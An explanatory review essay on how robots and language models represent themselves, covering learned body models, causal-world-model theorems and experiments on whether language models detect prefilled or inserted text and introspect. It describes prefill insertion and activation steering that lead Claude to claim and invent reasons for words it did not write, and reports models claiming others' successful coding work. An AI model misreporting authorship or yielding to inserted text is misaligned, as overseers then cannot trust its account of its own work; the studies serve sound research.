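In 2025, Yuhang Hu, Jiong Lin and Hod Lipson showed that a robot could learn a model of its shape and movement from ordinary video of itself. The same year, Sizhe Lester Li and colleagues trained a network on video of robots making random movements. The network can then predict from a single image how each visible point on the robot would move if a motor command changed slightly. The method worked for rigid robots and for a soft, air-driven hand, whose shape is hard to model manually.

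Besides these forward models of the body, an agent can learn a model of its own prediction errors. In *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents* (2018), Haber, Mrowca and colleagues put a simulated agent in a ten-metre-square room with up to two objects. One network, the world-model, learned to predict how the agent's actions related to what it saw. A second, the self-model, learned to predict how wrong the world-model would be over the next few steps. The agent favoured actions for which it expected large errors. It first learned about its own movement and then, as this became predictable, turned to the objects.

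This self-model has to keep changing, because the errors it predicts change as the world-model improves. Haber and colleagues point out that an agent that uses its self-model to seek out its own errors may fixate on something unpredictable, such as random noise.

The answers to the four questions differ a good deal between these cases:

| Representation | What sets its content? | What could show the agent that it is wrong? | Does it change with the machine? | Can the agent read it? |
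|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written body model | The designer's measurements | Nothing, unless the designer adds a check | No | Yes |
| "JP-B4" | The designer sets the symbol and storage rules, and the sensors supply the facts | New readings can correct the facts but not the rules | The facts do | Yes |
| AIXI's channels | The definition of AIXI | Nothing | No | No |
| The four-legged robot's body model | The robot's own test movements | A tilt that the model did not predict | Yes, after new tests | Yes, when it plans a gait |
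| The model of the agent's own errors | Past errors of the world-model | An error of a different size from the one predicted | Yes, as training continues | Yes, when it chooses an action |

### Using a fact without representing it

A network might use a fact about itself without storing it in a readable form. For example, a camera system could correct for the blur caused by its own turning but be unable to report, a moment later, that it had turned. In *From Prediction to Self*, Ye (2026) looked for this in a small recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next. The study is by one independent researcher and has not been peer reviewed.

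The network had 192 internal units and learned to predict a signal made of several noisy waves. The network's action, multiplied by two, was added to one of the waves, so its own actions affected what it observed. Ye then trained simple classifiers to read facts about the network's actions from its internal state.

In one experiment, the network acted in bursts with quiet periods between them, and its actions took two steps to affect what it observed. An extra training signal pushed it to encode whether it was currently acting. By the end of this training, a classifier could tell whether the network was acting with 95.3% accuracy, compared with 91.9% for a control network. Ye then removed the extra signal, froze all the weights, and ran both networks for another 5,000 steps. Accuracy was 94.9% for the first network but 53.9% for the control, close to guessing. Ye concludes that a network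 keeps a representation of its own activity only if that representation helps with prediction.

The control doesn't clearly support this. In the first network, the internal state determined the action. The control replaced the action with random noise that had the same average, spread and correlation from one step to the next. This cuts the arrow from the network's state to its action, but Ye doesn't make clear whether the arrow from the action to the observation remained.

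If the noise still affected what the control network observed, knowing that a burst was under way would have helped it predict, so its loss of that information contradicts Ye's explanation. If the noise had no effect, the network's observations contained no information about the bursts, and it is hard to explain how it reached 91.9% in the first place, unless it had learned when the bursts occurred. Separate controls that each cut one arrow would show which arrow matters.

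Freezing the weights creates another difficulty, because a frozen network can't gain or lose a representation through learning. A representation's usefulness therefore could not have helped preserve it during the test. If the inputs and internal state had stayed similar, the control's accuracy should have too. Its collapse suggests that something else changed, or that its accuracy had depended on constant retraining.

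Ye's other main result concerns memory. In this experiment the actions were random, and the classifier had to identify three kinds of period: acting, quiet, and the 50 steps just after a burst. It recognised only 12.3% of the steps just after a burst, even though training had pushed the network to encode them. Making the actions stronger added just 1.9 percentage points. Ye then gave the network one more input, a running record of how strongly it had been acting:

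τ(t) = 0.95 · τ(t − 1) + 0.05 · |a(t)|

Here a(t) is the action at step t. With this input, the classifier recognised 56.5% of the steps.

Ye calls the difference between using an action and encoding it the "encoding gap". But the two tasks also involve different times. The actions in this experiment took effect immediately, so predicting the signal required information about the current action but depended little on whether the network had acted 30 steps earlier. The low figure may only show that the network didn't retain information it didn't need. The extra input also comes close to providing the answer, since it falls gradually after a burst and is still at about 8% of its starting level 50 steps later.

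A further comparison gives better evidence that a network can represent actions more clearly without using them more. Ye trained two predictors on the same internal state and gave the current action to only one. Adding the action reduced the prediction error by 80.7% in a network with the running record and by 81.1% in a network without it. The record made past actions easier to read but didn't make the current action more useful. This is not very surprising, because the predictor received the current action directly.

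Ye also tried training the network to choose actions that would increase a predictor's advantage from knowing them. The network settled on a nearly constant action, and the advantage disappeared because both predictors could account for an action that hardly changed.

Most of these figures come from a single training run of a network with fewer than 100,000 parameters. They show that a network can predict well even when a classifier fails to decode the network's recent actions, but not how common this is in larger systems.

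### Whether competence requires a self-model

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) explains that the "good regulator theorem" of 1970 establishes only that some optimal controller responds to each state of the system in a fixed way. The controller could respond to every state identically, which would hardly count as a model. Yet people often cite the theorem to show that an agent that copes well with a changing world must have a model of that world, which is the first step in arguing that the agent must also model itself.

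Richens and Everitt prove a stronger result. An agent sees some facts about its environment, makes one decision and receives a payoff. They make three main assumptions:

- The decision does not affect the parts of the environment that determine the payoff.
- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves.
- The agent makes the best decision after any "local" change to any environmental variable, and after any random mixture of such changes, if it knows which change has occurred.

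A local change replaces a variable's value with a function of that value alone, for example by setting it to a constant. According to the theorem, for almost all such tasks, the agent's decisions under all these changes determine the complete causal graph of the variables that influence the payoff, along with their probabilities.

A simple example shows how decisions can reveal this. Suppose an agent can't see the weather and gets a point if it takes an umbrella on a rainy day or leaves it at home on a dry one. Rain has probability p, and someone forces it to rain with probability q. The agent should start taking the umbrella when

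q + (1 − q) · p = 0.5

If the agent switches at q = 0.375, then p, the probability of rain, must be 0.2. If someone also forces the air pressure to be low and the agent switches at q = 1/6, the probability of rain must have risen to 0.4, so pressure affects rain. If someone instead sets a barometer's dial to "low", the switching point should stay at 0.375. An agent that gets all three cases right has distinguished a cause of rain from something that only predicts it.

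Richens and Everitt also consider agents that fall slightly short of the best payoff. When the shortfall is small, errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to it. Some weak causal links may be impossible to recover.

The theorem doesn't show that the agent needs a self-model. The changes in the theorem apply only to the environment, not to the agent's decision, so an agent could meet every condition without knowing what causes its own outputs. The theorem's first assumption also means the agent doesn't need to know what its decision does to the environment, because the decision has no effect there that matters.

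Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) remove that assumption in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. They prove that an agent that adapts to changes in an environment its decisions affect must have learned a causal model of that environment. *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents* (Ceriscioli, 2026) gives the example of a sprinkler controller that is rewarded for a damp lawn and penalized for wasting water. Both the controller's decision and rain affect the lawn, and rain depends on the month. If the controller adapts to changes in this environment, its causal model must include the effect of its own output. This is part of a self-model, but it contains nothing about the process that makes the decision.

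Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that adapt to new goals rather than new environments. A goal may have up to n steps, and the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. They recover a model by giving the agent a choice between two ways to succeed and seeing which it attempts. If the true probability that an action leads to a certain next state is P, the error in the recovered probability is at most

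√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For example, suppose an agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent on goals of up to 101 steps. If the true value of a probability is 0.5, the agent's choices reveal it to within 0.1. Agents with long-term goals therefore need accurate models even if they often fail. But an agent that cares only about the next step can behave perfectly without its policy revealing anything about these probabilities.

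Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in random environments with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. The average error of the recovered model still fell as the agents learned to reach longer goals.

If the states include the position of a robot's arm, then a sufficiently capable robot must have learned how its commands move the arm. It must have a body model in the sense that someone could reconstruct one from its choices. But Richens and colleagues say their proof doesn't show that the agent uses such a model to plan, and it doesn't show that the agent can read one either. Ye looked for this same gap between having a model and using or reading it.

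The proof also requires the agent to see the whole state of its environment, so it doesn't cover the hidden power fluctuation. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state, and to less general agents.

To prove that competence requires a self-model, one would have to consider changes to the agent itself, such as a weaker motor or a fault in its decision process. Even then, an agent might cope with such changes without a self-model. A damaged robot could try stored gaits until one worked, without finding out which leg was broken.

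### Whether a self emerges from learning interventions

A self-model can also come from the difference between doing and seeing. *Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality* (2014) describes the do-operator as a tag that marks certain events as the subject's own, and compares it to how the immune system distinguishes the body from its surroundings. Without the tag, the subject's life would be like a "film with no recognizable protagonist". In this account the tag is part of the formal framework, so the agent doesn't have to learn it.

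Michael Timothy Bennett argues that an agent can learn the tag, because an ordinary variable can represent whether an event was an intervention, and a learner will find such a variable if it helps the learner reach its goals and the starting conditions allow it. *No Selves, No Consciousness* (Bennett, 2026) gives a formal version. A set of features is a "causal identity" candidate if every episode the agent caused contains all of them and every episode it only observed lacks at least one. The agent's first-order self is the weakest candidate, meaning the one compatible with the most possible situations.

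For example, suppose that whenever a robot moves its arm, current flows through the motor and the arm moves. When a person moves the arm, no current flows. "The arm moves" can't be a candidate, because it is also true when the person moves it. "Current flows" is a candidate, and so is "current flows and the arm moves". "Current flows" is weaker, so it becomes the robot's representation of its own agency.

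Bennett also proves that an agent sometimes needs such a tag. Suppose two episodes look the same to an agent, but it would do better to respond differently to the one it caused. If its internal state determines its actions, that state must differ between the two episodes for the agent to respond differently.

This is sound, but it leaves open where the tag comes from. A designer could supply it by wiring a copy of each command into memory, and the agent would have the tag without learning anything. The definition also starts with episodes already sorted into those the agent caused and those it observed, and sorting them is much of the problem.

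Confounding can mislead this method too. If the robot happens to move its arm only in the dark, and people move it only in daylight, "it is dark" also separates the two kinds of episode. Weakness might favour the current over the darkness, but the definition doesn't guarantee it.

Bennett tested the method for choosing between candidates in small simulated worlds of 32 to 64 states. He compared choosing the weakest rule that fitted the training examples with choosing the shortest. The two choices differed in about 31% of tasks. When he made some future situations more likely than others, the weakest rule lost an average of 0.2 bits compared with the best choice, and the shortest lost 7.3 bits. These results support choosing the weakest rule as a way to generalise. But the "self" in the simulations was a combination of features that Bennett had chosen in advance, and no agent had to discover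 its own actions by acting.

### Why some parts have to be fixed

Every learned self-model in this section began with something fixed. Pierce and Kuipers didn't tell their robot what its signals meant, but they did specify which ones it received and which it could set. The four-legged robot started with a list of its motors, and Haber and colleagues' agent started with a set of possible movements. Self-AIXI learns to predict its own policy but can't revise its input and output channels.

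An agent must start with some interface. To find out what an output does, it has to send a signal through it and record what follows. It could learn that a channel it had treated as an output does nothing, but only if it can already send signals and store readings. It also needs a rule for learning from the results. If it learned that rule too, it would need another rule to learn it with.

Animals also start with some structure. According to Nguyen and colleagues, genes help lay out the brain's maps of the body, in which neighbouring body parts mostly have neighbouring areas, and movement and touch refine these maps before and after birth. A fetus begins to move around the same time as its sense of touch develops, so it can start connecting movements with sensations while still in the womb.

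Fixed representations can also protect an agent from misleading evidence. A robot that could revise its list of motors might drop a working motor after a run of coincidences, and would then stop sending the commands that could reveal its mistake. But if a fixed list becomes wrong, the robot can't correct it, as with JP-B4's crossed cables.

A designer can reduce both risks by fixing the channels, letting the robot learn what they do, and adding a check for disagreement. Anderson and Perlis suggest comparing where a limb appears to be with where the joint sensors place it. A mismatch shows that something is wrong, but the robot would need further tests, or an engineer, to find out whether the fault is in the camera, the sensor or the arm.

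## Language models that read their own output

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It adds each new token to the text so far and uses the whole text to produce the next one. Its output therefore becomes input immediately and unchanged. A robot, by contrast, has to find the effects of its commands in a camera image that arrives later and also shows other things.

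A language model's own output is hard to tell apart from other text because a user's question, a web page and the model's reply are all tokens in one sequence. Ortega's agent likewise shares a single stream with the world, and nobody can divide that stream into actions and observations afterwards without a record of who wrote what. A chatbot's record consists of role markers, special tokens that indicate whose turn it is. But the markers can be wrong, because some interfaces let a developer write part of the model's turn, which is called prefilling. To notice a prefill, a model has to use something else, such as the style of the text or its own internal state.

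This makes language models a clean test case. A researcher can change who wrote a sentence without changing the sentence, or change a model's internal activity without changing the text. Such experiments can separate three abilities that are easy to confuse:

| Ability | What a test has to change | What it has to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising its own style | The style of a passage | Who wrote it |
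| Knowing that it produced a given output | Who wrote the passage | The words |
| Knowing what that output caused | The output | Everything else that affects later inputs |

### Treating its own words as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) begins with an imagined conversation in which a fast-food AI tells a customer that cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer says the menu is actually tacos, and the AI agrees. When the customer asks again, the AI goes back to cheeseburgers. Ortega and colleagues call this kind of error a self-delusion, because the model takes its own output as evidence about the world.

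The error comes from what the model learned in training. A person who writes that cheeseburgers are on the menu has probably read the menu, so the sentence is evidence that they are. A model that learns to predict human text learns this inference too. When the model generates the sentence itself, nobody has read the menu, but the model still treats the sentence as evidence.

A smaller example shows the mathematics. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns to predict the expert's choices and what follows. The model then has to choose without knowing where the prize is. It picks a box at random, say box 1. In its training data, a prize always followed the choice of box 1, so

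P(prize | A=1) = 1

It would have been just as certain if it had picked box 2. Treating the choice as an intervention leaves both locations equally likely:

P(prize | do(A=1)) = 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5

This is the same correction as the intervention posterior.

Experience can fail to correct the delusion. In another example from Ortega and colleagues, the best of five slot-machine arms pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert picks the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model imitates this expert and counts its own choices as evidence. Each time it picks arm 3, the odds that arm 3 is the best, compared with any other single arm, rise by a factor of 0.6/0.1, or six. If the arm then pays nothing, the odds fall by a factor of only three. Picking arm 3 and losing therefore doubles these odds.

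A model that conditioned on its actions settled on the best arm in one of three simulated runs of 20 choices each. In another run, it picked the same wrong arm 19 times and won five times. When the model treated its actions as interventions, it was choosing the best arm almost every time by the end of each run.

Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy called "counterfactual teaching". During training, the model predicts what the expert would do, then acts on that prediction. The expert then reveals what it would have done, and the training penalises the model for having given that choice a low probability. Suppose the model has picked box 1 without looking inside, and must name a box again. The expert names box 2 half the time, so the model learns that its first pick is not evidence of where the prize is. Ordinary training on what the model finds in the boxes corrects its predictions about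 their contents, because a box it picks at random contains the prize only half the time.

This requires an expert who knows the hidden facts and can respond to any situation the model gets into. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues considered it an open problem to achieve the same result from recorded demonstrations alone. In conversation, either party might produce any given token, so the model also has to learn what to infer from it in each case. Three binary symbols have eight possible histories if one party writes them all, but 64 if each symbol could come from either party. The delusion should matter less when the observations reveal the hidden facts, as when a customer pastes the menu into the chat.

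### Whether a model reacts differently to its own text

In May 2026, G. and Lindsey tested whether models distinguish their own text from other models' text (*From Simulation to Enaction*). They measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads probability over many possible next tokens and low when it puts nearly all of it on one. Five models, including Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B, read the answers all five had written to the same 20 prompts. Each model's entropy was lowest when it read its own answers.

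The base version of Llama, which had only learned to predict text, showed almost no difference, so the effect comes from post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. The effect broadened across intermediate versions of another model, OLMo-3 32B. After training on example replies, the model had lower entropy on its own text only inside the assistant's turn. After training on preferences between replies, it also had lower entropy on its own text in the user's turn or with no role markers. The effect also depended on model size, and was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters.

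This doesn't show that post-training cures self-delusion, because a model that wrongly takes its own words as evidence also becomes more certain after writing them, as in the example of the boxes. G. and Lindsey trace part of the effect to an internal representation of how surprising the latest token was. When they shifted this representation towards "unsurprising", entropy fell. A model's own text is usually unsurprising to it, so entropy could fall without the model representing who wrote the text.

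### Words placed in a model's mouth

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models can check an output against their earlier internal activity. He showed a model a sentence, such as one about a crooked painting, and asked which word came to mind, but he filled in the model's answer himself with an unrelated word, such as "bread". He then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Models typically replied that it was an accident.

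A model could reach this answer by rereading the sentence and working out what it would have said, or by using the activity it stored when it first read the sentence, which includes a prediction of its own reply. To test which it does, Lindsey changed the stored activity and left the text alone. He recorded the model's activity when someone asked it to talk about bread, subtracted its average activity for other words, and added the difference to its activity while it read the sentence. Claude Opus 4.1 could then claim that it had meant to say "bread", and would make up a reason why the word had come to mind.

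Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words on nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Opus 4.1. Adding the matching concept reduced the rate of disavowals most in Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and less in many of the others. Adding it after the inserted word, during the question about whether the model had meant that word, had no similar effect. So the concept did not simply make "bread" seem acceptable when the model judged it.

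Lindsey's change to the model's internal activity may have made the sentence seem to be about bread, in which case a model that worked out its answer afresh would also accept the word. Lindsey checked that models could still repeat the sentence, but a model can copy a sentence correctly even if its interpretation of it has changed. Either way, the model's answer depended on its internal activity and not only on the text. The answer was also false, because Lindsey had written the word. The model was judging whether the output fitted its earlier state, which is a good test of authorship only if nobody has tampered with that state.

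G. and Lindsey ran a related test on Llama-3.1-70B. They asked the model to think of a food and describe it, then to say whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer. After it had written the answer, they replaced its stored activity for the food request with activity from the prompt "Describe haggis". If the model had freely chosen another food, it reported a prefill that had not happened. With suitable timing, the replacement had this effect for all eight topics they tried, from foods to philosophers.

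G. and Lindsey could also stop the model from recognizing real prefills. In five topics, the model initially put the probability that its answer had been prefilled between 0.56 and 0.99. After they swapped in activity that matched the prefilled text, this probability fell below 0.01 in four topics and to 0.16 in the fifth. They conclude that the model compares its answer with a stored intention. But the stored activity also contains the question, so the model may instead have detected that the answer didn't fit the question, as when a request to describe haggis gets an answer about pizza.

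The swap changed the verdict even when it was made just before the verdict, which suggests that the model makes the comparison only when it has to report. The part of the swap that changed the verdict was separate from the representation of surprise that affected entropy. A model can therefore use different mechanisms to react to its own text and to report who wrote it.

### How well models spot inserted text

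Tests of whether models recognise their own writing have given mixed results. In studies that Lindsey reviews, Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that models could to some extent distinguish their own text from text by people and other models. Davidson and colleagues, using different prompts, found that models simply picked the answer they thought was best.

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (June 2026), Wang, Mahajan and colleagues measured separately whether models detect text inserted into their output and whether they resist it. They asked models harmless questions, such as whether they preferred indie games or blockbusters, and kept only questions that a model answered consistently across seven rewordings. They then inserted text arguing for the other option into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier turn. A model detected the text if it said,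 when asked, that the text was not its own, and resisted it if it returned to its usual preference.

Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never misidentified its own text as inserted. With the most helpful prompting Wang and colleagues tried, it detected 95% of the changes to its reasoning. But it often detected an insertion without resisting it, or the reverse. When the inserted text was the start of its answer, Opus 4.5 said in 28% of cases that the text was not its own but still went along with it. When the text was in an earlier turn, it returned to its usual preference in 28% of cases without detecting the insertion.

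Anthropic's models detected inserted reasoning much more often when another model had rephrased it, but they were not consistently more likely to resist it. Resistance depended mainly on whether the text argued against the model's preference. Imitations based on the model's own replies were harder to detect. Much of the models' apparent ability to identify their own text may therefore come from recognizing its style.

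Longer transcripts gave models other clues. Opus 4.5 was good at distinguishing its own coding work from other models', but was close to chance on ordinary chats. GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim successful coding attempts as their own, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 denied authorship of nearly everything, including most of its own successes. In one case, the testing software added hidden tags to GPT-5.2's messages. Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a clue, and removing them changed the results substantially.

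To avoid such clues, Wang and colleagues gave 14 models the same conversations, in which they had replaced some of the assistant's turns. Opus 4.6 did best, with a 0.80 probability of rating a replaced turn as more suspicious than an original one. Guessing would score 0.5. But all the models saw the same conversations, so the original turns can't have been every model's own. The score measures how well a model notices a turn that doesn't belong, which it could do without recognising its own work.

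Models rarely mentioned replaced turns unless asked, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did so unprompted. These two are among the newest models in the experiments here, but their developers have since released stronger ones.

### Whether models have privileged knowledge of themselves

A model has privileged knowledge of itself if it can learn something about itself that an outsider with the same records could not. Binder and colleagues argued in 2024 that models have such knowledge, because a model trained to predict its own behaviour did better than a stronger model trained on the same records of that behaviour. Song and colleagues replied in 2025 that models are generally best at predicting models similar to them, and every model is most similar to itself. They found no further advantage from being the same model. Similarity therefore explains Binder's result without the model having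 to inspect its internal states.

Other results from 2025 are harder to explain by similarity. Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky choices, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to make choices using randomly chosen weights for the features of its options. The model could then report those weights fairly accurately without seeing any of its choices.

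Lindsey's "injected thoughts" experiment tests access to internal states more directly. He told a model that he might add a concept to its internal activity, then asked whether it noticed one. At the best setting, Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported noticing something before or as it mentioned the concept, so that it couldn't work out the answer by reading its own reply. In 100 trials without an injection, the standard Claude models never claimed to notice one. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) also reports no false alarms, and finds that the ability comes from post-training. Suppressing the internal activity behind refusals improved detection by about 50%, so ordinary prompting may understate the ability.

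Lederman and Mahowald's *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (March 2026) shows how limited this knowledge can be. They repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection 54% of the time and Llama 3.1 405B 32%, but neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. Of Qwen's wrong guesses, 75% were "apple". A model that could partly read the injected concept should make wrong guesses related to it, but these guesses were mostly common, concrete words.

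Lederman and Mahowald also found that injections made Qwen affirm some odd claims. At one setting that produced many detections, it affirmed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. At many layers, it was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself, though at some layers it was clearly more likely to report one in itself. The best reading is that the models can detect some unusual internal activity but often identify little about its cause.

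### Whether models copy self-reports from people

Human text is full of people saying what they meant, what they noticed and why they made a mistake, so a sceptic can object that a model could learn to reproduce such remarks without any access to its own states. The invented reasons for saying "bread" fit this objection well.

Lindsey's intervention changed the model's internal activity while leaving the text the same, and the model's answer changed. A model that only followed a script based on the visible conversation would have given the same answer. But the model may still have learned from people which words to use when an output doesn't fit its earlier state, and those words may make its self-knowledge seem richer than it is.

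Wu and Xiao's *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (June 2026) proposes avoiding the problem by studying agents that have not learned from human language. It leaves open whether such agents could be conscious. In the experiment, two agents had to cooperate, but each could see only its own state and needed to know the other's. They started without a language and learned to communicate with a vocabulary of seven tokens. They had no built-in token for "I" and no component designed to represent themselves.

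The agents learned to send messages mainly about their own states, which the task more or less required. They also learned to use an echo channel, which returned each agent's messages to it, to detect when the echo didn't match what they had tried to send. This resembles how animals deal with reafference by comparing predicted and actual input. Wu and Xiao argue that this circuit couldn't be predicted from the task alone or from the agents' design alone.

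The experiment suggests that a system can learn to check its own output without human descriptions to copy. But the designers supplied the echo, and comparing seven possible tokens is much simpler than knowing whether one meant a sentence. The experiment also can't show that a language model's reports arise the same way, because language models learn from human text.

### Knowing what an output caused

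A model could know that it wrote a sentence but misjudge the sentence's effects. For example, the fast-food AI might correctly report that it had written "cheeseburgers" and still treat the sentence as evidence about the menu. Conversely, counterfactual teaching could train a model to stop treating its own words as evidence even if it could not report which words were its own.

Suppose a language model working as a programmer edits a file, runs some tests and sees one fail. Even if it recognises the edit as its own, it doesn't know whether the edit caused the failure, because the test might have been failing already. It can find out by undoing the edit and running the test again. GPT-5.2 and Gemini tend to claim successful work as their own, which suggests that models sometimes confuse who did something with how it turned out.

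The experiments on inserted text test whether a model can tell who wrote an output, not whether it can tell what the output caused. G. and Lindsey also did not study models working as agents, whose own text alternates with files and the results of commands. To test whether a model can identify the effects of its outputs, researchers could randomly choose one of two commands to place in the model's turn, keep everything else the same, and ask the model which later inputs depended on the command. They should also vary who wrote the command, because a command to delete a file has the same effect whether the model generated it or someone else inserted it.
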